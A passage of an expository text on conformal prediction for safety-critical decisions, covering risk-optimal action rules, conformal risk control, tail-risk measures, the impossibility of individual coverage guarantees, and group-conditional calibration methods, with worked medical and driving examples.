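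The method relies on an assumption about data that nobody has seen. The tail model is mathematically justified only in the limit as the threshold rises, and *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes the method's coverage as asymptotic and subject to conditions. River flows may well satisfy these conditions, since the same physical process produces both moderate and extreme floods. The assumption is harder to defend for an image classifier, because its worst errors may come from a kind of image absent from the calibration set.

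In most systems, a very low rate of harm therefore has to come partly from something other than coverage. A system whose sets miss the true outcome 1% of the time can still keep harm at or below one in a million if at most one miss in 10,000 causes harm. Showing that so few misses cause harm requires studying what happens after a miss, such as whether a backup system catches it, because calibration data don't record this.

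### Charging for the outcomes left out

The max-min rule ignores losses from outcomes outside the prediction set, so it treats a loss of 10 there the same as a loss of 10,000. In *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, Wang and Dobriban asked how a decision maker should act to keep the *expected* loss low, knowing only the prediction set and its coverage.

For an action a, let ℓ_in be its largest loss over the outcomes in the set and ℓ_out its largest loss over the outcomes outside. Let q be the probability that the outcome is in the set, which is at least 1 − α. Then

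expected loss ≤ q·ℓ_in + (1 − q)·ℓ_out.

The right-hand side is a straight line in q, so it is highest at one end of the range from 1 − α to 1. At q = 1 it equals ℓ_in, and at q = 1 − α it equals (1 − α)ℓ_in + α·ℓ_out. The larger of the two is

worst-case expected loss = ℓ_in + α·max(0, ℓ_out − ℓ_in).

An action's expected loss is at most the worst loss inside the set plus α times the amount, if any, by which the worst loss outside exceeds it. A distribution that puts all its probability on the worst outcome inside and the worst outcome outside reaches this bound, so the bound can't be tightened without more information. Wang and Dobriban's rule picks the action that minimises it. With α = 0, the rule is the same as max-min.

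To see when the extra term matters, they multiplied the largest losses in the chest X-ray task by ten:

| True label | No Action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 100 | 0 | 70 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung Opacity | 90 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Suppose the prediction set is {Normal}. No Action has a loss of 0 inside the set and up to 100 outside it, so its worst-case expected loss is 100α. Additional Testing has a loss of 6 inside the set and at most 3 outside, so its worst-case expected loss is 6 for every α. For the other two actions, it is at least 8. The rule therefore selects No Action when α is below 0.06 and Additional Testing when α is above 0.06. Under the original matrix, the worst-case expected loss of No Action would be 10α, and the switch would occur only at α = 0.6, far beyond any level in practical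 use.

The other sets with a single label switch even earlier:

| Prediction set | Max-min action | Rule switches to Additional Testing above |
|---|---|---|
| {Normal} | No Action | α = 0.060 |
| {Pneumonia} | Antibiotics | α = 0.045 |
| {COVID-19} | Quarantine | α = 0.030 |

At the usual α of 0.05, a patient with the set {COVID-19} gets further tests instead of quarantine, while a patient with the set {Normal} still goes home. When α is above 0.06, every non-empty set leads to Additional Testing, so the system is very safe by this measure, but the X-ray no longer affects the decision.

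Unlike the max-min choice, these switching points depend on the exact losses. If the loss of 100 were 120, the switch for {Normal} would move from 6% to 5%. The choice of action also depends on the true miss rate. A hospital that calibrates once with 200 cases at α = 0.05 has a 23% chance of a true miss rate above 6%. In that case, a rule that assumes a 5% miss rate would send patients with the set {Normal} home, but the same rule using the true rate would have them tested.

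### How the rule performed

Wang and Dobriban's full method, Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction (ROCP), also designs the sets. It works much like Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), the max-min method of the previous section. For each case and each coverage level t, it finds the action that minimises

t × (the loss that the action stays within with probability t) + (1 − t) × (its largest possible loss).

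It then divides coverage among the cases to keep the average of this quantity low. A calibration step ensures marginal coverage of at least 1 − α even if the model's probabilities are wrong.

On the X-rays, Wang and Dobriban compared the two methods over 20 random splits of the data. Under the original losses, RAC had a slightly lower average loss actually incurred by patients, but ROCP made fewer critical mistakes, meaning choices of the worst possible action for a patient's true condition. Under the severe losses, RAC's average loss rose sharply as α grew, while ROCP's stayed stable and much lower. ROCP also made almost no critical mistakes under these losses. For α above 0.06, this is because it always orders tests, which is never the worst possible action.

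Wang and Dobriban also applied the rule to three standard kinds of conformal set instead of the specially designed ones. Under the severe losses, average loss was lower than with max-min at every α from 0.05 upwards.

The second experiment used photographs from BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. An off-the-shelf object detector estimated whether a hazard was close ahead, whether a vehicle was close on the left, and whether one was close on the right. The system could keep going, stop, or steer left or right. The penalty was 60 for a collision, 6 for stopping on a clear road, and 2 for stopping on a blocked one. Steering had a penalty of 3, plus 2 more if there was nothing ahead to avoid.

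Suppose the set contains two outcomes, in which the road ahead is either clear or blocked and both sides are free. Within the set, the loss is at most 5 for steering left and up to 6 for stopping, so max-min steers left. But if the set is wrong and there is a car on the left, the loss from steering left is 65. The worst-case expected loss of steering left is therefore 5 + 60α, so Wang and Dobriban's rule stops instead once α is above 1/60, or about 1.7%. Cases like this may be why RAC's average loss began to rise at about α = 0.03. ROCP's average loss was equal to or lower than that of every other method at all the levels tested, and it had fewer collisions than RAC.

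The authors rightly call this a toy experiment. Each decision concerns a single photograph, and a hazard counts as close if it appears large enough and low enough in the image. The experiment does not simulate braking or other drivers' reactions. The results show that the rule avoids a specific weakness of max-min when mistakes are heavily penalized, but they are weak evidence about driving. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) has since adapted the same formula to decisions made in sequence.

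### A penalty that can be too small

The derivation above assumes that the outcome lies outside the set with probability at most α *for the patient in question*. This is conditional coverage, which no useful method can guarantee without further assumptions. The algorithm guarantees only marginal coverage. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge this and rely on experiments to argue that the rule still helps.

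The clinic from the previous section gave the set {Normal} to the half of its patients with clear X-rays and all four labels to the other half, for an average coverage of 96.5%. With the severe losses and α = 0.05, the rule gives No Action a worst-case expected loss of 5 for a clear X-ray, and sends the patient home. But 3% of these patients have pneumonia, 1% have COVID-19 and 3% have lung opacity, so the true expected loss is 3 + 1 + 2.7 = 6.7. This is higher than both the supposed worst case and the expected loss of Additional Testing, which is 5.69.

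The bound fails even when averaged over the whole clinic. It is 5 for the clear X-rays and 6 for the ambiguous ones, an average of 5.5, but the true figures are 6.7 and 4.4, an average of 5.55. The sets miss less often than the target allows, but all the misses fall on patients for whom a miss does serious harm.

ROCP's own sets would avoid this error if the model's probabilities were correct, because the method would send both groups for tests. No guarantee covers the case where the probabilities are wrong.

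### Bounding the average loss directly

Another approach calibrates the loss itself instead of the coverage. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, assume that a system has a setting λ that makes it more cautious as it increases, such as the threshold for highlighting suspicious pixels in a scan. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration case i, which must never exceed some maximum B and never increase as λ increases. To keep the average loss below a target r, the method chooses the smallest λ for which

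(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ r.

The proof resembles the one for coverage. Suppose someone also knew the new case's loss and chose the smallest λ that kept the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below r. Since the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected loss at that setting would be at most r. In practice the new case's loss is unknown, so the method uses the maximum loss, B, in its place. This can only make the setting more cautious, which never increases the loss. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to split conformal prediction.

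In one of their experiments, a model marked the pixels of polyps in images of the gut, and the loss was the share of polyp pixels it missed. The target was 10%. With 1,000 calibration images, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Individual calibrations therefore often exceeded 10%, which the guarantee allows because it also averages over calibration sets. Related methods bound the average loss with high probability for a single calibration. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Risk Training* that one of these, Learn Then Test, also handles losses that rise and fall with λ, but typically gives looser bounds.

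The requirement that caution never increases the loss rules out many real decisions. In the X-ray task, ordering more tests helps sick patients but adds 6 to the loss for each healthy one, so the total loss can go up or down. A hospital could still use the method to limit the loss from missed disease alone. If it ignores the requirement, the average loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces the requirement with a measure of stability, or how much the average loss changes when one case is removed from the calibration data. The average loss then stays within the target plus an error term. For general bounded losses, the error term shrinks roughly as 1/√n, provided that the cases are independent, λ takes values on a fixed grid and some value of λ gives zero loss.

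### Rare severe losses

The same average loss can come from very different distributions of harm. If a model misses 10% of polyp pixels on average, it could be missing a thin edge of every polyp, which may be harmless, or missing one polyp in ten completely. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, a refinement published in October 2026, makes better use of the same data, but its guarantee is still a bound on expected loss.

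A bound on the average loss puts some limit on how often severe losses occur. If losses are never negative and their average is at most 1, a loss of 100 can happen to at most 1% of patients. Lowering that limit to one in a million requires an average of at most 0.0001. With B = 100, the formula then gives a minimum of 100/0.0001 − 1 = 999,999 calibration cases, the same as for coverage.

A more direct option is to control the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss among the worst-off share of cases. Suppose that in one clinic every patient has a loss of 1, while in another one patient in 100 has a loss of 100 and the rest have none. The average loss is 1 in both clinics, but among the worst-off 5% of patients it is 1 in the first and 20 in the second. Value at risk, which RAC uses, doesn't capture this difference in severity. At α = 0.05 it is 1 in the first clinic and 0 in the second,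 which makes the second look better.

Yeh and colleagues extended conformal risk control to this measure. Their method picks a cut-off t in advance, using separate data, and replaces each loss L with

t + max(0, L − t)/(1 − δ),

where 1 − δ is the share of worst-off cases. It then applies ordinary risk control to the new losses, whose average is never below the conditional value-at-risk. They used it to limit the worst financial losses in operating a battery that stores electricity. Training the model with this limit in mind gave higher average profits than adding the limit afterwards.

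The transformation also multiplies the maximum loss, which increases the amount of calibration data needed. If the largest loss is 100, keeping the overall average below 10 requires at least nine calibration cases, but keeping the average of the worst 5% below 10 requires at least 199. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) describes tail control as fundamentally difficult because the events that determine the tail appear least often in the data. The worst-off 5% is taken across all patients, so the limit can hold even if everyone in that 5% belongs to the same small group.

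## Why no useful guarantee holds for every individual case

A doctor shows a patient the prediction set {pneumonia, pulmonary embolism} and says there is a 95% chance that it contains their disease. That figure applies to a patient drawn at random from the population that supplied the calibration cases. Given this patient's age, history and test results, which the doctor already knows, the chance could be anything from 0 to 100%.

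As the earlier example of patients under 25 showed, a 95% average can hide a small group whose sets are always wrong. In general, if a group makes up a share p of the cases and all the misses fall inside it, coverage within the group is 1 − α/p, or zero if p is no larger than α:

| Group's share of cases | Lowest coverage in the group that a 95% average allows |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | 0% |
| 10% | 50% |
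| 20% | 75% |
| 50% | 90% |

Similar arithmetic limits how many individuals can have poor coverage. Each patient's features imply some probability of a miss, and these probabilities average at most α. At most a share δ of patients can therefore have a miss probability above α/δ, because otherwise the average would exceed α. This means that at least a share 1 − δ of cases have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ, as Colombo (2026) states in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of patients have coverage of 50% or more. If a hospital calibrates once with 1,000 cases and wants to be 95% confident in the bound, the 50% drops to about 38%. The bound also doesn't identify which patients are in the other 10%.

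Coverage is uneven in ordinary data too. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) built prediction sets with a target miss rate of 5% for a spam filter. Over eight runs, the sets missed the true label for 6.7% of messages with few dollar signs and 2.9% of messages with many.

### How medical papers misread the sets

Jessica Hullman, in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, lists misconceptions she has come across in medical papers. The first is that conformal prediction provides individualised uncertainty. Her example is a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that starts from the fact that each patient is unique, calls for methods that give all of them reliable advice, and then presents conformal prediction as a tool "that can produce personalized measures of uncertainty". Hullman names only this paper and does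 not count others that make the mistake.

The guarantee is easy to mistake for one about the individual patient, because the sets differ from patient to patient. In a reply to a reader, Hullman suggests that people make this mistake because they see a patient's own data going into the set. She also warns against dismissing conformal prediction altogether because its simplest version's guarantee holds only on average. Other versions offer guarantees for groups chosen in advance.

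How much the average matters depends on who bears the errors. A reader of the post who works with health insurance claims reported very good coverage from prediction sets over long periods, even through the Covid pandemic. Someone who adds up thousands of predicted claims cares mostly about the average. The reader noted that a patient deciding whether to have a biopsy has little reason to care about the average.

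### The impossibility theorem

In symbols, the conditional coverage that the patient wants is

P(Y is in C(X), given X = x) ≥ 1 − α,

for every combination of features x and, if the guarantee is to be distribution-free, for every distribution. Vovk proved that any method with such a guarantee produces useless sets, adapting a lemma from Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). The result applies when no exact combination of features has a positive probability of occurring, which is the case if any feature is a continuous measurement. For a numerical outcome, the set then has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. For a finite list of labels, the set contains each label with probability at least 1 − α, however implausible that label is for the patient.

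The proof compares two worlds that the data can hardly tell apart:

1. Take the real world and a small region R of the feature space that contains the patient. Let ε be the probability that a random case falls in R.
2. Pick any label y, such as COVID-19. Imagine a second world that is identical except that everyone in R has COVID-19.
3. The guarantee has to hold in the second world too. There, the set for a patient in R must contain COVID-19 with probability at least 1 − α.
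4. The n labelled cases can differ between the two worlds only if at least one of them falls in R. The probability of that is at most nε.
5. So in the real world, the set for a patient in R contains COVID-19 with probability at least 1 − α − nε.

With 1,000 labelled cases, a region with a probability of one in a million and α = 0.05, this comes to 94.9%. Since R can be as small as we like, the only bound that works for all regions is 95%. The same argument applies to every other label, not just COVID-19. For numerical outcomes, the imagined world spreads the outcomes in R over an enormous range, which the interval has to cover.

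Angelopoulos and colleagues give a shorter version of the proof in which R is a single point. They add a tiny probability of drawing one particular patient with one particular outcome, then let that probability shrink to zero. They also stress that the theorem applies to every distribution with continuous features, including well-behaved ones. A method that gives narrow intervals when outcomes vary smoothly and wide ones otherwise would fail in the second world, where the data would almost certainly look just as smooth.

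### What this means for a list of diagnoses

The theorem limits prediction sets just as severely when there is only a short list of possible labels, as in most of the decisions discussed so far, even though an infinitely long interval can't arise there. If each of K labels is in the set with probability at least 1 − α, the average size of the set is at least (1 − α)K. The chest X-ray task has four labels, so at α = 0.05 the set would contain at least 3.8 of them on average.

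A method that ignores the patient's data does equally well. It returns all four labels with probability 95% and an empty set with probability 5%. Every patient then has exactly 95% coverage, and the sets contain 3.8 labels on average.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, derive the same limit from classical testing theory. Leaving a label out of the set amounts to rejecting it in a test. If the test rejects the true label at most 5% of the time for every patient and every distribution, then it also rejects a label picked at random at most 5% of the time, so it detects wrong labels no better than a random draw that ignores the data.

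In the X-ray task with the original loss matrix, the max-min rule chooses Additional Testing whenever the prediction set includes Lung Opacity, whatever else it contains. A method with distribution-free conditional coverage would have to include Lung Opacity at least 95% of the time for every kind of patient. The system would then order tests for at least 95% of patients with clear X-rays, and the classifier's output would have almost no effect on the decisions.

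### Every group above a minimum size

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is achievable, one that requires average coverage of at least 1 − α within every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. With δ = 0.1, a clinic's prediction sets could no longer fail for all its patients under 25 if they made up a tenth of the total, but the sets could still fail for everyone in a smaller group.

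There is a simple way to achieve this. Run any method with marginal coverage at the stricter level 1 − αδ. For any group G with probability at least δ,

αδ ≥ P(miss) ≥ P(miss and in G) = P(G) × P(miss, given G) ≥ δ × P(miss, given G).

Dividing by δ shows that the miss rate in G is at most α. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the required marginal coverage is 99.5%. At that rate, about 5 patients in 1,000 get a wrong set. Even if all 5 belong to the same group of 100, the miss rate in that group is 5%.

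The cost rises as the protected groups get smaller. The last column below assumes that prediction errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for everyone:

| Smallest protected group | Marginal coverage needed | Minimum calibration cases | Interval width compared with 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 95% | 19 | 1 |
| 10% | 99.5% | 199 | 1.43 times |
| 1% | 99.95% | 1,999 | 1.78 times |
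| 0.1% | 99.995% | 19,999 | 2.07 times |

Barber and colleagues describe the 99.5% intervals as extremely wide. If errors follow a bell curve, these intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals, which may be tolerable. The increase can be much bigger if large errors are more common. Under a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard model of such errors, the 99.5% intervals are 2.3 times as wide as the 95% intervals.

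Lowering the allowed miss rate can have a larger effect when the model predicts labels. In the clinic example, half the patients had clear X-rays, and the set {Normal} missed the true condition for 7% of them. If the clinic allows a miss rate of 5% across all its patients, it can send everyone with a clear X-ray home. If it allows only 0.5%, it can send home at most 7.1% of its patients, or one in seven of those with clear X-rays, and the other six need tests.

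### Why a cleverer method barely helps

Simply raising the overall coverage seems crude, because a better method might widen the sets only for groups that need it. Barber and colleagues proved that there is almost nothing to gain from this if the guarantee must hold for every group above the minimum size and for every distribution. Let L(c) be the shortest average length of intervals with marginal coverage c, for someone who knows the true distribution. For continuous features, their theorem implies that any method meeting the group requirement has an average length of at least

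(1 − α) × L(1 − αδ).

With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the method's intervals can be at most 5% shorter on average than the shortest possible 99.5% intervals. Even that reduction would come from occasionally returning an empty set at random, which is of little use to a patient.

The reason is that "every group" includes some strange groups. For example, the 10% of patients whose blood pressure will respond most unusually to a drug are defined by their outcomes, while the guarantee covers groups defined by features. But when features are continuous, no two patients have exactly the same ones, so in an enormous list of patients drawn from the population, the unusual responders can also be picked out by their exact features. If this list were the whole population, they would be a group defined by features alone, with a probability of 10%, and the guarantee would apply to them.

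A limited sample from the list almost never contains the same patient twice, so it looks just like a sample from the real population. The method must therefore also cover the unusual responders in the real population at least 95% of the time. It can miss at most 5% of the most extreme 10% of outcomes, which is 0.5% of all patients, so it must again cover at least 99.5% of them.

Guaranteeing protection for all groups, without specifying them, requires prediction sets as large as those needed to protect the unluckiest groups. Some of these groups can be identified only afterwards, and nobody would ask a hospital for a guarantee about them. The result leaves open whether recognisable groups can be protected.

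### When patients share the same features

The theorems assume that exact combinations of features are too rare to learn from. If a system records only an age band and a sex, many patients share each combination, and the system can calibrate separately for each one. Vovk notes that this gives true conditional coverage, and that the sets can be small if the combination is common enough in the data.

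The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, and a finite threshold at 95% coverage requires at least 19 cases for each, or 19,456 in total if they are spread evenly. With 20 such features, the total is about 20 million. Storing measurements as whole numbers doesn't avoid the problem. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) extends the impossibility result to features that are not fully continuous. If enough of the probability lies on values that each occur less often than about once in n cases, coverage at those values is still hard to guarantee. For example, the number of possible digital X-ray images is finite, but no two patients have the same one.

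Using fewer features makes the guarantee achievable, but it then applies to a group average. A woman in her forties would get a guarantee about women in their forties, averaged over everything the system does not record or use. A safety argument based on this guarantee would need enough calibration cases for every combination of features that can occur in use. It would also need evidence that the risk doesn't vary much among patients with the same combination, or a reason why an average over them is acceptable.

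### When similar patients have similar outcomes

In the impossibility proof, outcomes change abruptly at the edge of a tiny region. If outcomes can't change that abruptly, a method can learn about a patient from similar patients. Suppose a system calibrates on a patient's nearest neighbours, and the chance of a score below any given threshold differs by at most 3 percentage points between the patient and each neighbour. Then 95% coverage among the neighbours means at least 92% coverage for the patient, and a target of 98% would ensure at least 95%.

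The labelled cases alone can't justify the 3 points, since a sudden change in a region without data is consistent with everything observed. *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) describes a closely related obstacle. Suppose a doctor wants to know the blood pressure that 95% of patients with exactly these features will stay below. Without assumptions, no method can put a useful confidence interval around that number. The paper attributes this to bias, which here is the error from using data on patients who are not quite the same.

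The limit on how much outcomes can differ between similar cases therefore has to come from knowledge of how those outcomes arise. An engineer may be able to derive from physics how fast the stress on a wing can change with its load. This is much harder in medicine. Two patients whose records differ only in an entry for penicillin allergy can react very differently to the same prescription, so anyone making a safety argument would also have to justify how they measure similarity.

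There must also be enough neighbours. If 10 features are spread evenly over their ranges and a neighbourhood covers a tenth of each range, it contains one case in 10 billion, so finding 19 neighbours would take about 190 billion cases. Lei and Wasserman, among others, constructed methods whose conditional coverage approaches the target as the data grow and the neighbourhoods shrink, if the distribution is smooth enough. This convergence is good evidence that a method is sensibly designed, but a hospital with 1,000 cases can't use it to calculate its current error.

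Stronger assumptions can provide a guarantee for each individual case without data on similar cases. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook prediction interval for linear regression has exactly the promised coverage at every combination of features. This requires the average outcome to be a linear function of the features, with normally distributed noise that has the same variance for everyone. A safety case would have to show that these assumptions hold for every patient, including unusual ones about whom there is little data.

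### When the groups are limited in advance

Barber and colleagues also studied guarantees for a restricted family of groups, such as fixed age bands or all sufficiently large neighbourhoods of similar patients. Their method computes a threshold for each sufficiently large group that the patient belongs to and uses the highest. Coverage then holds in every group in the family that makes up at least a fraction δ of the patient population, but the intervals may be wide, and computing them may be impractical when the family is large.

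The width of the intervals depends on the family's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points whose every subset can be picked out by some group in the family. For spherical neighbourhoods in d features, it is d + 1. Barber and colleagues show that the intervals are close to the best of their type if the VC dimension is small compared with δn/(ln n)², where n is the number of calibration cases. If it reaches about 2n, the family is so flexible that the earlier lower bound applies again, at least for methods whose guarantee covers all exchangeable data.

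With 20 features, the VC dimension of the neighbourhoods is 21. For δ = 0.1, the expression δn/(ln n)² is about 12 with 10,000 calibration cases and 524 with a million. The theorem contains an unspecified constant, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that even the natural family of "patients like this one" needs a lot of data.

A safety argument also has to explain why misses could not be concentrated in a group that has no guarantee of its own. Guarantees for men, women, the young and the old do not rule this out. Suppose the four combinations of age and sex are equally common, and the miss rate is 10% for young women and old men but zero for young men and old women. Each of the four groups with a guarantee then has a miss rate of 5%, although the rate is twice that for half the patients.

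### Limiting how uneven coverage can be

Another option is to accept that some patients will have worse coverage and limit how much worse. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, treat the miss rate as a function of the patient's features, m(x), and control its overall size in a way that penalises high values. The measure is the Lᵏ norm,

(average of m(X)ᵏ)^(1/k).

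With k = 1, the Lᵏ norm of the miss rate is the ordinary average miss rate. Lee and Ren mainly use k = 2. If half the patients have a miss rate of 10% and the rest have none, the average is 5% and the L² norm is 7.1%. If 5% of patients always get a wrong set and the rest never do, the average is still 5%, but the L² norm is 22%.

Keeping the L² norm of the individual miss rates at or below 5% would be a considerable improvement on 95% marginal coverage. At most 0.25% of patients could have no coverage at all, compared with 5%, and at most 1% could have coverage of 50% or less, compared with 10%. Raising marginal coverage to 99.75% would be enough to achieve this, because the square of a probability is never larger than the probability.

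Lee and Ren try to avoid such a blanket increase by controlling a weighted miss rate, such as an average over patients close to a given point, instead of the exact individual one. Their guarantee holds exactly for finite samples and any distribution. In simulations and on a dataset of abalone measurements, the method also kept individual miss rates well controlled. Where ordinary conformal prediction already had even coverage, the method's sets were about the same size.

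The formal guarantee still concerns the weighted rate. The local average could be acceptable even if one patient's sets never contained the right answer, provided the sets for surrounding patients always did. To apply the guarantee to individuals, a safety argument would have to show that risk is nearly constant across the region the weights cover. This again assumes that similar patients have similar risk, but an error in that assumption would affect only the claim about individuals, not the guarantee itself.

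Colombo proposes measuring the unevenness after calibration by the variance of coverage across cases. A smaller variance gives a better bound for individuals. At α = 0.05, if the variance were known to be 0.01, at least 90% of cases would have coverage of 65% or more, instead of the 50% that follows from the average alone. Colombo estimated variances between 0.007 and 0.015 for four conformal methods on four public datasets.

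Colombo estimates the coverage at each point from a few nearest neighbours, and their number grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. For several thousand cases the rule gives eight neighbours, so chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.006 in the estimates even if coverage were exactly 95% at every point. Much of the measured unevenness may therefore be noise, which would make the method look worse than it is. But averaging over neighbours can also hide small pockets of very poor coverage.

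Colombo's theorem allows for errors in the local coverage estimates only if there is a known limit on them that holds at every point. If the estimates could be wrong by up to 5 percentage points, the bound for 90% of cases falls from 65% to 0%. Proving a tighter limit would require the same kind of assumption about similar patients that measuring local coverage was supposed to replace.

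## Guarantees for groups and outcomes fixed in advance

A hospital usually needs guarantees only for a short list of patient groups, such as those defined by age band, ward or type of scanner, and it can fix that list before looking at the calibration data. It can then achieve 95% coverage in each group without any assumptions beyond those of ordinary conformal prediction. This requires more calibration data and often produces larger prediction sets.

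### A separate threshold for each group

The simplest method is Mondrian conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003. It sorts the calibration cases into groups that don't overlap, computes a threshold from each group's scores, and uses that threshold for new cases in the group. A new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases in its group, so the proof for split conformal prediction applies to each group unchanged.

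The sample-size rules also apply to each group separately. At 95% coverage, every group needs at least 19 calibration cases. In a calibration set of 1,000 patients, a ward with 2% of the patients contributes 20 on average, but has about a 38% chance of contributing fewer than 19. If it does, the prediction set for each of its patients will contain every possible outcome.

Even groups with enough data for a finite threshold can end up with poor coverage, because each group may draw an unlucky calibration sample. A group calibrated on 50 cases with a 90% target has an 11% chance of coverage below 85%. Among 20 such groups, the chance that at least one falls below 85% is about 90%.

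Guaranteeing coverage for each group can also change the system's decisions. The clinic in the earlier example would have to send everyone for tests if clear and ambiguous X-rays each needed 95% coverage.

### Groups that overlap

A diabetic woman over 70 belongs to three groups, each with its own threshold. Calibrating separately for every combination of groups soon leaves too little data for each, and using the highest of the three thresholds can make the sets much larger than necessary. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) instead fits one threshold that varies with the patient's features.

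Their method builds on quantile regression, which finds a threshold by minimising a penalty called the pinball loss. For a threshold θ and a calibration score S, the penalty is

(1 − α)(S − θ) if S ≥ θ, and α(θ − S) if S < θ.

At α = 0.05, raising the threshold slightly increases the total loss by 0.05 per unit for each case already covered and reduces it by 0.95 per unit for each case missed. The total loss is lowest when these balance, at 19 covered cases for each miss, or 95% coverage.

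The threshold can also be a sum, g(x) = β₁φ₁(x) + … + β_dφ_d(x), where the user chooses the functions φ and the regression finds the numbers β. To cover groups, the user defines one φ for each group, equal to 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The threshold for a woman over 70 is then the number for women plus the number for over-70s. Because the regression can adjust each group's number separately, the balance of 19 to 1 has to hold within each of these groups.

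For a new case, the method works as follows:

1. Take a candidate outcome y and compute its score S for the new case.
2. Fit g to the n calibration cases and the new case together, as if y were its true outcome.
3. Put y in the prediction set if S is no higher than g(x).

Including the new case in the regression serves the same purpose as the "+1" in split conformal prediction. When y is the true outcome, the regression treats all n + 1 cases alike, so the new case is no more likely to be a miss than the other members of its groups. Leaving it out gives ordinary quantile regression, which had noticeably low coverage in simulations when the number of β's was 5 to 10% of the number of cases. Gibbs and colleagues prove that any score lower than an accepted one is also acceptable, so the method only has to find the highest acceptable score and doesn't need a new fit for every candidate.

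For every group G on a list of d groups, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(outcome in the set, given a case in G) ≤ 1 − α + d/((n + 1)P(G)).

The lower limit holds for any distribution, while the upper one requires scores without ties. The slack arises because a function with d adjustable numbers can pass exactly through up to d scores, and those cases count as covered. The slack can only raise coverage above the target, which makes the sets larger but no less safe. Since (n + 1)P(G) is roughly the number of calibration cases in the group, keeping the slack to one percentage point requires each group to have about 100 cases for every group on the list. With 20 groups, that is 2,000 cases from each. A randomised version of the method removes the slack and has exactly the target coverage.

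Like the guarantee for split conformal prediction, the guarantee for groups fixed in advance averages over calibration sets. It also applies only to the groups listed, so women over 70 must be listed separately even if women and people over 70 are both on the list.

### Protection against a list of shifts

The functions φ don't have to mark groups. In general, for every non-negative function f that the regression could have fitted, coverage is at least 1 − α in the population obtained by reweighting cases with features x in proportion to f(x), provided the relationship between features and outcomes stays the same. Statisticians call such a change a covariate shift. If f is 1 for over-70s and 0 for everyone else, the shifted population consists only of over-70s, so the group guarantee is a special case.

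Suppose the list contains a constant and the patient's age. The guarantee then also covers a hospital where each age's share of patients equals its share in the calibration data multiplied by a factor proportional to age, so the ratio of 80-year-olds to 40-year-olds is twice as high. The guarantee holds for every shift in the family, so nobody has to know which one will occur. A list with only the constant gives ordinary marginal coverage, and a list of all possible functions would give the conditional coverage that no useful method can guarantee.

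A list can't grow indefinitely, because once the regression has more adjustable numbers than cases, it can fit every score exactly, and the prediction set contains every possible outcome. Gibbs and colleagues handle very flexible families by adding a penalty for complicated thresholds. Coverage then no longer matches the target under every shift, but the fitted regression gives an estimate of the gap for each shift.

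The method was tested on data about US communities, with the task of predicting the violent crime rate from income, unemployment, age and racial make-up. The test used 650 communities for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing, with a 90% coverage target and 200 random splits. The list fixed in advance contained a constant and four racial percentages, and a penalised part handled the other features. The method reached the target both overall and when communities were weighted by each racial percentage, whereas split conformal prediction reached it only overall. Coverage also improved in the communities with the highest share of each racial group, although these groups of communities were not on the list. For the penalised features, the method correctly estimated that coverage was too low in communities with older populations.

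A second experiment dealt with groups that are unknown for new cases. The task was to identify, from a microscope image, which of 1,339 genetic treatments a cell had received. Images from different laboratory experiments look slightly different, and a new image may not be labeled with the experiment that produced it. Gibbs and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that an image came from each of 14 laboratory experiments and used those probabilities as the functions φ. Coverage was then close to 90% across laboratory experiments and cell types, while the coverage of split conformal prediction varied widely.

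Choosing the list requires judging which failures matter. Listing everything to be safe can make the prediction intervals longer, as adding irrelevant features did in simulations.

### Groups defined by the outcome

The most important group for safety is often the people who have the disease. In the clinic example, overall coverage was 96.5%, but the sets left out lung opacity for 3 of every 8 patients who had it. Those three had clear X-rays and so got the set {Normal}, while the other five had ambiguous X-rays.

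Mondrian calibration can prevent this even though nobody knows a new patient's disease in advance. It compares each candidate diagnosis only with calibration patients who had that diagnosis. To decide whether lung opacity belongs in the set, it uses the threshold from past lung opacity patients. That threshold is the right one for patients who have lung opacity, so at most 5% of them get a set without it. Each diagnosis needs its own 19 calibration cases, which can be hard to find for a rare disease.

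*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends this to groups that overlap and depend on features and outcome together, such as women with pneumonia. Group membership can also be a probability. If a hospital doesn't record patients' ethnicity but can estimate it from other data, the guarantee can still cover ethnic groups, provided the estimated probabilities are right.

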